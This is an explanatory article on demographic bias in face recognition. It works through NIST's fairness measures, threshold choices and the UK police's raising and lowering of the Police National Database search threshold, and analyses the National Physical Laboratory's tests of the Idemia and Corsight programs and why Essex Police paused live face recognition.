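The gallery in NIST's current one-to-many test, like most real galleries, has groups of unequal size. It holds about 350,000 people from four regions, from 94,115 East Asian women down to 10,675 West African women. NIST sets each program's threshold to give an FPIR of 0.002 for Eastern European women, of whom there are 27,994. It highlights results including an FPIR for East Asian women about 200 times that baseline and one for West African women about 19 times it. Dividing each FPIR by the number of enrolled people from the group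 gives what NIST calls the implied FMR. The implied FMR is about 60 times that of Eastern European women in the East Asian result and about 50 times in the West African one, so most of the contrast between the two results comes from the unequal group sizes. NIST therefore warns that its FPIR figures are useful for comparing programs on this gallery but are a poor guide to FPIR on others. It also warns that the implied FMR is unreliable for programs that do not compare the probe with every enrolled face.

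Researchers already knew that a test's population affects its result. In *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011) found that varying the race of the people in the non-matching pairs substantially changed the accuracy estimates.

### Reducing many groups to one number

The table on NIST's demographics page, last updated in March 2025, covers one-to-one programs. For false matches, it divides people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The threshold gives each program an overall FMR of 0.00003. Since nobody can easily compare 50 rates for each of hundreds of programs, NIST adds several summary measures:

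- The worst-to-best ratio is the highest group FMR divided by the lowest.
- The ratio of worst to geometric mean is the highest FMR divided by the geometric mean of all of them, which for n groups is the nth root of their product.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is the average difference between two groups divided by the mean rate. The usual form halves the result, so that it runs from 0 (all groups equal) to 1 (one group has all the errors).

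NIST first compared these measures in a draft report of July 2022, Interagency Report 8429. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST found none of them perfect but favoured the ratio of worst to geometric mean. Nearly all programs scored between 1 and 2 on that ratio for misses, while scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

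Four invented programs show what the measures leave out. The second column gives each program's false matches per million comparisons in each of four groups of people.

| Program | False matches per million | Worst to best | Worst to geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 100 | 100 | 31.6 | 0.96 |
| B | 1, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.01, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
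| D | 500, 500, 500, 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-to-best ratio is the same for A, which has a high false-match rate for one group, and B, which has a high rate for three. It also depends heavily on the lowest rate, which a tester estimates from the fewest errors. The ratio is undefined if one group has no false matches, and zeros cause the same problem for the geometric mean. The other two measures rate B as much fairer than A, although two of the groups have 100 times as many false matches under B and the other two have the same number. That rating is reasonable as a measure of how much one group stands out, but misleading as a measure of how many people face a high rate.

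None of the measures in the table distinguishes B from C, although C makes a hundredth as many errors. They all give D a perfect score, even though every group has a higher error rate under D than under any other program. They also don't show which group has the highest rate. NIST therefore prints the best and worst FMR beside the summary figures, along with separate ratios for region, sex and age. NIST says that the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC (2024), requires both the Gini coefficient and the ratio of worst to geometric mean.

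A company can choose the comparison that suits it. After the July 2022 results, Corsight AI, an Israeli company, announced that its program had equal false match rates for men and women across the black and white test groups. But Biometric Update reports that in the full comparison, the program's worst false match rate for any group was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

### A threshold for each group

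If a program's false match rate (FMR) differs between groups, the operator can raise the single threshold until the group with the highest rate meets the target. Grother and colleagues give an example in which the policy allows one false match in 5,000 and a newly tested group has five times as many. Raising the threshold brings that group back within the policy, but it also increases misses in every group, and its only other effect is to lower the other groups' FMRs, which were already acceptable. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and their collaborators had suggested giving each group its own threshold instead.

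The following figures are invented, but they show what is at stake. They continue the example with FPIRs of 1.0% and 9.5%.

| Policy | FPIR, first group | FPIR, second group | Misses, first group | Misses, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set for the first group | 1.0% | 9.5% | 5% | 4% |
| One threshold, set for the second group | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8% | 7% |
| Separate thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% | 7% |

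Separate thresholds keep the FPIR at 1% for both groups and lose fewer true matches than the high common threshold. The case for them is strongest where a false positive harms the person searched for, for example by getting them stopped by the police. However, separate thresholds leave the second group with more misses than the first. With a program like this one, the operator cannot equalize both the false-positive rates and the identification rates.

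Grother and colleagues argue against group-specific thresholds mainly for identity checks, where the system would read a person's group from a passport and look up the threshold. If passports from certain countries came with low thresholds, they expect a black market in those passports to develop. This objection hardly applies to a watchlist search, where nobody presents a document. But a camera system would have to guess each person's group from the face, using software that may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Setting the threshold by the enrolled person's group might avoid the guess, since most false matches are within a group and the police often have a record of a suspect's sex and ethnicity. It would work badly for people whose records are wrong or who belong to no single category.

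The operator would also have to measure each group's FPIR, because thresholds usually come from the supplier, which calibrates them on its own test photographs. NIST advises operators to test the installed system, in bulk searches if necessary, and to set one threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. Grother and colleagues accept that this may be unnecessary when that group rarely appears, such as elderly people at a nightclub. Separate thresholds would require a reliable test for every group, and even 500 non-mated searches for each of NIST's 50 groups would total 25,000. The thresholds would also need updating as the watchlist changed, because adding people from one group raises that group's FPIR.

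## The UK Police National Database: a threshold raised and then lowered

British police raised the threshold for face searches of the Police National Database in 2024, after learning that one threshold gave unequal false-positive rates, and reversed the decision a month later. The database, which serves as the gallery, pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from other bodies, including Police Scotland and the National Crime Agency. It went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham called for a national intelligence system.

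Police forces make about 25,000 face searches of the database each month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The probe usually comes from a security camera, phone, doorbell camera or social media, and the gallery consists of police photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search software, which comes from the company Cognitec, for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

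### The test photographs

The laboratory reused photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different program. The 401 volunteers came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and from the Police Cadets. They were 12 to 76 years old, and 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The photographs were custody-style portraits, pictures taken on a police-type smartphone, snapshots from a digital camera, and selfies.

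The gallery included one custody-style portrait of each of the 401 volunteers, and the other 3,513 photographs of them were the probes in the mated searches. The non-mated searches used all 3,914 photographs as probes, with the volunteer's own portrait left out of the gallery. The rest of the gallery was about 180,000 fillers, which were real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. The laboratory balanced the fillers across six groups, with about 30,000 photographs each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

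The probes were much better than most crime-scene pictures. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while the average face in the QMUL-SurvFace surveillance test is 20 pixels wide. When the first result looked anomalous, as it did for 28 probes, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and search again, as police operators can.

With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two of the others and could not process the photograph in the last.

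### Reading the identification rate at a chosen FPIR

The laboratory then applied five thresholds to the same searches.

| Threshold | FPIR | Identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

To find the identification rate at a chosen FPIR, a reader goes down the FPIR column to the last row within that limit. For an FPIR of 1%, that is the 0.85 row, which gives 97.4%. The 0.80 row exceeds the limit, so the rate at exactly 1% lies between 97.4% and 99.0%. If the FPIR grows by a constant factor for each equal step down in threshold, it reaches 1% at a threshold of about 0.82, where the identification rate is about 98.4%. For an FPIR of 0.1%, only the top row is within the limit, and the identification rate lies between 91.9% and 97.4%.

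Each step down the table adds more false positives per additional person found than the one before. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people in every 1,000 mated searches and adds two false positives in every 1,000 non-mated ones. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds three more people and adds 195 false positives.

The table can also be used to infer the threshold the police use. The government's *Summary* reports an identification rate of over 99% at that threshold but does not name it. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, also refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The program reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, so the police threshold must be in that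 range, where the FPIR in the test was at least 2.7%.

### Differences at 0.80 and at 0.90

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR is 2.7%, but the rate is 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The differences are larger when the results are also split by sex.

| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | Found at 0.80 | Found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
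| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the FPIR was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women, and newspapers repeated this ratio. At 0.70 it was about five times, although many more searches returned a stranger. Ratios at the higher thresholds also depend on very few false positives. About 1,640 of the non-mated searches were of white volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% can hardly represent more than one false positive.

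At 0.90 no search returned a stranger, so the differences in FPIR disappear, but the identification rates differ. The program found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, and it missed 17% of Black men but only 1% of Asian men. The NIST study would lead one to expect such differences when a single threshold applies to groups whose scores differ. The harm also shifts from innocent people who are falsely matched to crime victims, who are the people mainly harmed by missed matches.

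The 0.85 threshold is a compromise. At that setting, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and no other group had more than 0.4%, while the identification rate ranged from 95.3% for Black men to 99.6% for Asian men.

The government's *Summary* describes the program as more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include every threshold in the laboratory's table at which the program finds 99% of people.

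### Who a false positive harms

A false positive at a border gate or a shop door affects the person in front of the camera. In a search of the Police National Database, it affects someone whose custody photograph is wrongly listed as a possible match for the unknown suspect in the probe image. That person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, while the person in the probe loses nothing.

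That person's image may be in the gallery unlawfully. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, put the number of unlawfully retained custody images in the database at "hundreds of thousands". Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million.

The FPIR measures how often a search wrongly returns a candidate for probes from each group. The National Physical Laboratory also counted how many of the people returned in non-mated searches came from each group. Most belonged to the same group as the probe, so the mix of people returned depends heavily on whose photographs the police search with. The laboratory therefore recalculated its results as if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. The table shows the share of wrong first-place candidates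 from four of the six groups.

| Probes | Threshold | Searches returning anyone | Black women | Black men | Asian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | None | 100% | 20% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Same mix as arrests | None | 100% | 4% | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.70 | 34% | 37% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Same mix as arrests | 0.70 | 13% | 9% | 16% | 27% | 29% |

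The laboratory concluded that the make-up of the probes can affect the outcome more than the program's bias. In 1,000 non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.70, a Black woman would wrongly come first about 126 times if the probes were balanced and about 12 times if they matched arrests. For white men, the figures are about 14 and 38.

But changing the probes does not remove the program's bias. Black women make up about 1% of the people arrested in these figures but 9% of the wrong first-place candidates, while white men make up 69% of those arrested and 29% of the wrong first-place candidates.

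A threshold makes the lists much shorter but less balanced between groups. With balanced probes, Black women come first about one and a half times as often as white men without a threshold, and about nine times as often at a threshold of 0.70. Without a threshold, however, every search returns strangers, up to 200 of them under the laboratory's assumptions. An evaluation that compared only the groups' shares would therefore favour the setting that lists the largest number of innocent people.

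### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The real gallery is roughly 100 times larger than the test gallery. The government's *Summary* gives about 19 million searchable images, while Parliament's research office, POST, gave over 16.5 million facial records in 2026. One figure may cover photographs and the other the templates made from them, but neither source explains its count.

Going from 180,000 to 19 million images multiplies the gallery by about 106. At a threshold of 0.85, where the FPIR in the test was 0.2%, the independence formula from the first section gives:

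FPIR = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^106 ≈ 19%

With 16.5 million records the result is about 17%, so the disagreement over the database's size makes little difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the same formula raises the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 94%. The test found no false positives at 0.90, but that does not guarantee there would be none in the full database. A true rate of one in 1,300 could easily produce no false positives in the test, yet it would rise to about 8% with 19 million images.

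These figures illustrate the effect of size and do not measure the live system. They also seem too high. If the police setting is 0.80 or lower, the formula implies that at least 94% of searches should return somebody, but only 56% did, according to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

Part of the gap may come from repeated photographs. A person arrested five times may have five images in the database, and the fourth and fifth add little to the chance of falsely matching a stranger. Blurred probes also tend to score lower against everybody.

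The mix of people also matters. The test gallery held equal numbers from six groups, but most people police arrest are white men. The next table assumes that the database holds 19 million images with the same mix as arrests and that false matches occur only within a group.

| Group | Images in test gallery | Images in assumed database | FPIR in test at 0.80 | FPIR by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
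| Black women | 30,000 | 190,000 | 9.9% | 49% |
| Asian men | 30,000 | 1.4 million | 5.3% | 92% |
| Black men | 30,000 | 1.6 million | 0.4% | 20% |
| Asian women | 30,000 | 130,000 | 3.0% | 12% |
| White women | 30,000 | 2.5 million | 0.1% | 8% |
| White men | 30,000 | 13.1 million | 0.0% | unknown |

Under these assumptions, searches for Asian men would produce false positives most often, whereas in the test searches for Black women did. About seven in ten of the people searched for would be white men, so their false-positive rate would largely determine the overall rate. That rate cannot be estimated from the test, which recorded no false positives for white men at this threshold. Depending on its value, the overall FPIR could be between 10% and 79%. Only non-mated searches of the real database, using typical police images, could narrow this range.

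### The threshold changes of 2024

Wilding and Boffey reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from the laboratory's work for the Home Office. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. According to NPCC documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

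This fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost, because a "possible match" is anyone the program returns, whether or not it is the right person. Two invented cases, each with 100 searches, produce the same percentages.

| | Case A: 10 of the 100 people are in the database | Case B: 50 of the 100 people are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 56 returned: 10 with the right person, 46 with strangers only | 56 returned: 50 with the right person, 6 with strangers only |
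| Higher threshold | 14 returned: 9 with the right person, 5 with strangers only | 14 returned: 14 with the right person, none with strangers only |
| Correct matches lost | 1 | 36 |

In case A the higher threshold has almost no downside, and in case B it removes most of the system's value. Some evidence points towards A. In the laboratory test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. Few searches end in a confirmed identification. A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or 2%, though the searches covered a database of child abuse images as well as the Police National Database.

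However, Pangelinan and colleagues found that a threshold set on good portraits rejects most enrolled people when their faces are small and blurred. If many police probes are that bad, a threshold that loses 8% of matches in the laboratory could lose most of them in practice. The forces could have settled the question by rerunning, at both thresholds, past searches in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, and counting the correct matches lost at the higher one.

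According to the NPCC's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". Their position makes sense if a wrong candidate takes up only an operator's time and a missed one leaves a crime unsolved. The Home Office relied on the same reasoning when it said that trained officers review every result before the police act.

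Pete Fussey, a professor who had reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and said that wrong matches also waste police time. APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee the police, said that the system had gone into use without adequate safeguards and that the absence of known harm was due to luck.

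The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, the laboratory had delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October.

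### Candidate lists and human review

The case for the lower threshold depends on the people who check the lists. A trained operator first compares the returned faces with the probe. If the operator thinks one matches, an investigating officer reviews it along with the other evidence. The police treat the result as intelligence, which can suggest a line of enquiry but cannot serve as proof.

The laboratory did not test this stage, which is difficult because the program picks the few images out of 19 million that most resemble the probe. The wrong candidates are therefore the ones that a person is most likely to mistake for the suspect. The threshold also determines how many chances there are for such a mistake. In case A, with 25,000 searches a month, the lower threshold produces 11,500 lists that contain only strangers, and the higher one produces 1,250. If operators and officers between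 them wrongly accept someone from one in 500 of these lists, that is 23 people a month at the lower threshold and two or three at the higher one.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. In spring 2025, the same inspectorate had encouraged forces to use face searches more fully, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

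In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the police term for searches of this kind. Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result, which led to what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action". Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, gives these passages from the report.

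The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Some users had searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. The laboratory's figures do not apply to such searches, because it used only sharp probes.

The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. That is about 216,000 lists to check. The share was 56% before the 2024 change, but the two figures may not cover the same forces or systems. CaraComp also reports that police do not always record their searches. Without those records, an inspector cannot trace how a person became a suspect, and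 it would be hard to establish how many people were wrongly investigated.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reached similar conclusions from its own audits. Police complied better with the rules when using live cameras than when searching stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO asked forces for better records, training and checks on accuracy and bias.

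Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said treating results as evidence greatly increases the risk of innocent people being arrested for crimes in towns they have never visited. This can happen because a national gallery lets a force compare a suspect with people photographed anywhere in the country. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, said the police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately.

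### The replacement

The Home Office had already bought a new algorithm when it published the test in December 2025. An independent test had found that the new algorithm could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026 and expected the new system to enter service that year. The inspectors found continuing bias, which suggests that forces were still using the Cognitec program during at least part of the inspection, which was due to begin by the end of March 2026.

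The law is changing separately. The inspectorate found that no comprehensive statute governs police use of face recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know when a search is lawful. A week before the inspectorate's report, the government published its response to a consultation on the subject, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The same day, the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

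## The Idemia and Corsight tests: what "not statistically significant" means

The National Physical Laboratory has tested two more programs on the same 401 volunteers. The Home Office bought the first, from Idemia, to replace Cognitec's program for searching police photographs. The second, Apollo 4 from the Israeli company Corsight, is for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert an officer to a possible match. For each program, the laboratory found thresholds at which differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because the programs make few or no errors at those thresholds.

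### Idemia: no errors between 3,052 and 3,981

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the Cognitec searches with the same probes and gallery. The right person came first in every mated search, with a score of at least 3,981. No stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 therefore gives an identification rate of 100% and an FPIR of zero.

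To look for differences between groups, the laboratory had to move the threshold outside that range:

| Threshold | FPIR | Identification rate | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,010 | 5% | 100% | Lower FPIR for the oldest group |
| 2,212 | 2% | 100% | None |
| 2,343 | 1% | 100% | None |
| 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 100% | No errors to compare |
| 6,660 | 0% | 98% | Higher identification rate for the oldest group |
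| 7,727 | 0% | 95% | Identification rate, by sex and by ethnicity |

At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's program had an FPIR of 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cognitec's program, at an overall FPIR of 2.7%, had a nearly hundredfold gap between the same two groups, so Idemia's is much more even on these photographs. At a threshold of 7,727, Idemia's program found 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men.

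The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person normally do. The laboratory left those comparisons out of the non-mated results. If it had counted them, the FPIR would probably have been above zero at every threshold in the error-free range.

According to the government's *Summary* of the test, the new national matching service will take its settings partly from these results.

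### Corsight: three thresholds and two watchlists

The Corsight test used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which the volunteers mixed with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each, making 3,988 passes. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran the recordings through the program with the volunteers on a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, and again with them removed. Police watchlists are much shorter, so the laboratory estimated the FPIR for lists of 18,000 and 1,800 by dividing the measured rate by 10 and by 100.

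| Threshold | Identification rate | False alerts | FPIR, 180,000 photographs | Estimate for 18,000 | Estimate for 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory judged the program equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63 with either of the shorter lists. At 50, the FPIR differed significantly between groups, at 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people on the full list. On a list of 18,000, the rate for Black women would be about 0.27%. That is above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments, and the laboratory judged the program not equitable. On a list of 1,800, the rate would be 0.027%, and the laboratory judged the program equitable.

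The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists all three thresholds but gives the finding on demographic differences only for 55 and 63.

### What zero errors can rule out

A program with a low but nonzero false-positive rate can easily produce no false positives in a test. If the true FPIR is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With the 3,914 non-mated searches in the Idemia test, zero false positives therefore rules out an FPIR above 0.077%, or about one in 1,300, with 95% confidence, but doesn't rule out a lower one.

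The rule assumes independent searches, but these used repeated photographs of the same 401 people. In the Cognitec test, such repetition roughly doubled the standard error of the 2.7% FPIR, which for independent searches would be:

√(0.027 × 0.973 ÷ 3,914) = 0.26%

The laboratory reported 0.5%. Independent searches would give a standard error that large if there were only about 1,050 of them. The same calculation for the other two programs gives similar answers:

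| Test | FPIR | Searches or passes | Standard error if independent | Reported standard error | Equivalent independent searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec at 0.80 | 2.7% | 3,914 | 0.26% | 0.5% | about 1,050 |
| Idemia at 2,010 | 5.0% | 3,914 | 0.35% | 0.6% | about 1,300 |
| Corsight at 55 | 0.17% | 3,988 | 0.07% | 0.13% | about 1,000 |

These equivalents are rough because they come from rounded figures. With 1,000 independent searches, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true FPIR at 0.3%, or one in 330. In the worst case, where all of a person's photographs give the same result, the limit is 3 ÷ 401, or 0.75%.

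For Corsight at a threshold of 63, a limit of 0.3% on the full list becomes about 1 in 3,300 on a list of 18,000. Zero alerts alone cannot support the figure of "under 1 in 20,000" in the laboratory's table.

The scores just below the threshold provide better evidence. In the Corsight test, the FPIR roughly halved with each 3.5-point rise in the threshold. Continuing that pattern from 55 to 63 gives an FPIR of about 1 in 29,000 on a list of 18,000, which fits the laboratory's figure. Idemia's FPIR halved about every 140 points, which would put it near 1 in 30,000 at a threshold of 3,500. So the true rates are probably far below the limits from the rule of three. But these projections extend into a range with no data, and the pattern did not hold in NIST's largest galleries, probably because of twins and other relatives. A national database contains many more relatives than a gallery of 180,000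 photographs.

### Seven false alerts from three people

Comparing groups requires more observed errors than measuring an overall rate. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's program gave seven false alerts, all caused by three volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman set off about five in her ten walks, and the men one each.

The laboratory's test for a difference between ethnic groups gave a p-value of 0.24. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Of the 401 volunteers, 168 were white, so three people picked at random would include no white person about one time in five.

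At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers caused false alerts, and again none was white. If the ten had been picked at random, that would happen only about one time in 250. At 40, the FPIR was 10.2% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, and the difference between ethnic groups was highly significant. The software and video were the same at each threshold. The evidence of a difference weakens between 50 and 55 because there are fewer false alerts to compare, and nothing in the results suggests that the software treats the groups alike at 55.

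A test of this size could miss even a tenfold difference in false-positive rates. Suppose a program falsely flags one in 100 Black people and one in 1,000 white people. Among 111 Black and 168 white volunteers, it would be expected to flag about one Black person and no white people, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant. Testing at lenient thresholds, as the laboratory did, is the sensible way to find such differences with 401 people, and the results at thresholds of 40 and 50 are the best available guide to what happens at 55.

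The identification rates are based on more data. At 55, Corsight's program identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. That gap is about three standard errors, which would normally count as significant for two groups chosen in advance. But it is the widest gap among the 15 pairs of the six groups, and comparing all six together gave a p-value of 0.15. The laboratory also noted that more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, when the identification rate was highest for other reasons. The gap could be real or partly an effect of the day.

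### What the laboratory means by "equitable"

In the Idemia report, the laboratory calls a system equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if they differ by an amount that is not statistically significant, or if the difference is inconsequential for the people affected in actual use. The Corsight report uses much the same rule, under which any significant difference must be inconsequential.

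The last condition is the laboratory's answer to the objection that a difference remains, and it is a reasonable one. Measured rates are never exactly equal, and a passer-by has little reason to care whether the chance of a false alert is one in 50,000 or one in 100,000. The chance matters to that person if it is high enough to lead to a police stop, and the 1 in 1,000 guideline offers a limit to check it against. But "inconsequential" describes only one person's risk on one occasion. If nearly all the false alerts fall on one group, members of that group who often pass cameras will still face nearly all the mistaken stops.

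The second condition is much harder to defend, because it makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, almost any program would qualify. A program can also pass before anyone has compared its results for the worst-affected group with the guideline. At a threshold of 55 and a list of 18,000, the estimate for Black women is 0.083%, just inside the limit of 0.1%. Two more false alerts from the same woman would have put the estimate over the limit. The program would probably still have passed, because a difference that depends on one person is not statistically significant.

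A stricter rule would require the upper end of the plausible range to stay below the limit for every group. The standard error for Black women at 55 is as large as the estimate, so adding two standard errors gives about 0.25% for a list of 18,000, and the program would fail. For a list of 1,800 the figure is 0.025%, or one in 4,000, and the program would pass comfortably. The case for using it with short watchlists therefore does not depend on statistical significance.

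The laboratory's watchlist held equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people, while Essex Police do not normally record the make-up of theirs, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Since false matches occur mostly between people of the same demographic group, tripling the share of Black women on a watchlist would roughly triple the risk of a false match for Black women passing the cameras.

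### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police began regular live deployments in August 2024, using Corsight's software, which Digital Barriers supplies, at a threshold of 55. The force had promised in an earlier assessment to use a setting of "0.6 or above", a figure from the laboratory's test of NEC's program, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out the mistake, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

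The force also commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system on its own vans. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with the laboratory's 89%. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. False alerts were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone", as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. If each misidentified person had a 25% chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

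The force has given two accounts of why it stopped. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a review by the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, links the pause to three false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025. It also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge findings, the reason the force later gave the press. Both may be true, since the last deployment was on 26 August, the day of the third false alert. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) confirms that the pause came before the ICO's audit and followed "potential accuracy and bias risks".

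The three alerts also show a limit of the laboratory's test, which enrolled only custody photographs, whereas a police watchlist can include whatever picture a family has. In the first alert, the watchlist picture was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third involved a side-view photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, so a buyer might have expected a threshold of 63 to prevent all false alerts, but it would not have prevented the third.

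### Two studies, one threshold

Essex Police received the laboratory's results about three months after Cambridge's. Cambridge had found a significant difference in identification rates and suggested a threshold below 55, while the laboratory found no significant difference and called 55 equitable. A non-significant result does not contradict a significant one, particularly when both tests find a difference in the same direction. Black men had the highest identification rate in both tests.

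The gap between 50.7% and 89% is harder to explain. The cameras, locations and watchlists all differed, and Cambridge's figure comes from the equipment the force uses. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed. The force has not published an explanation.

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. He said that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but add 0.23% to false alarms, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% fits the rates for the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. Essex watchlists average about 2,000 photographs, so the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or roughly three extra false alerts for every 100,000 strangers. Lowering the threshold looks much better at that rate, although it would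 also bring the program closer to the threshold at which the laboratory found unequal false-positive rates.

The force also says that neither study found disproportionate misidentification by the program. But the laboratory did find it at thresholds of 50 and below, and the Cambridge researchers thought chance alone did not explain their four in six. False alerts are very rare at a threshold of 55 with a short watchlist, and there are too few of them to show whether they fall equally across groups.

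### The return to the streets

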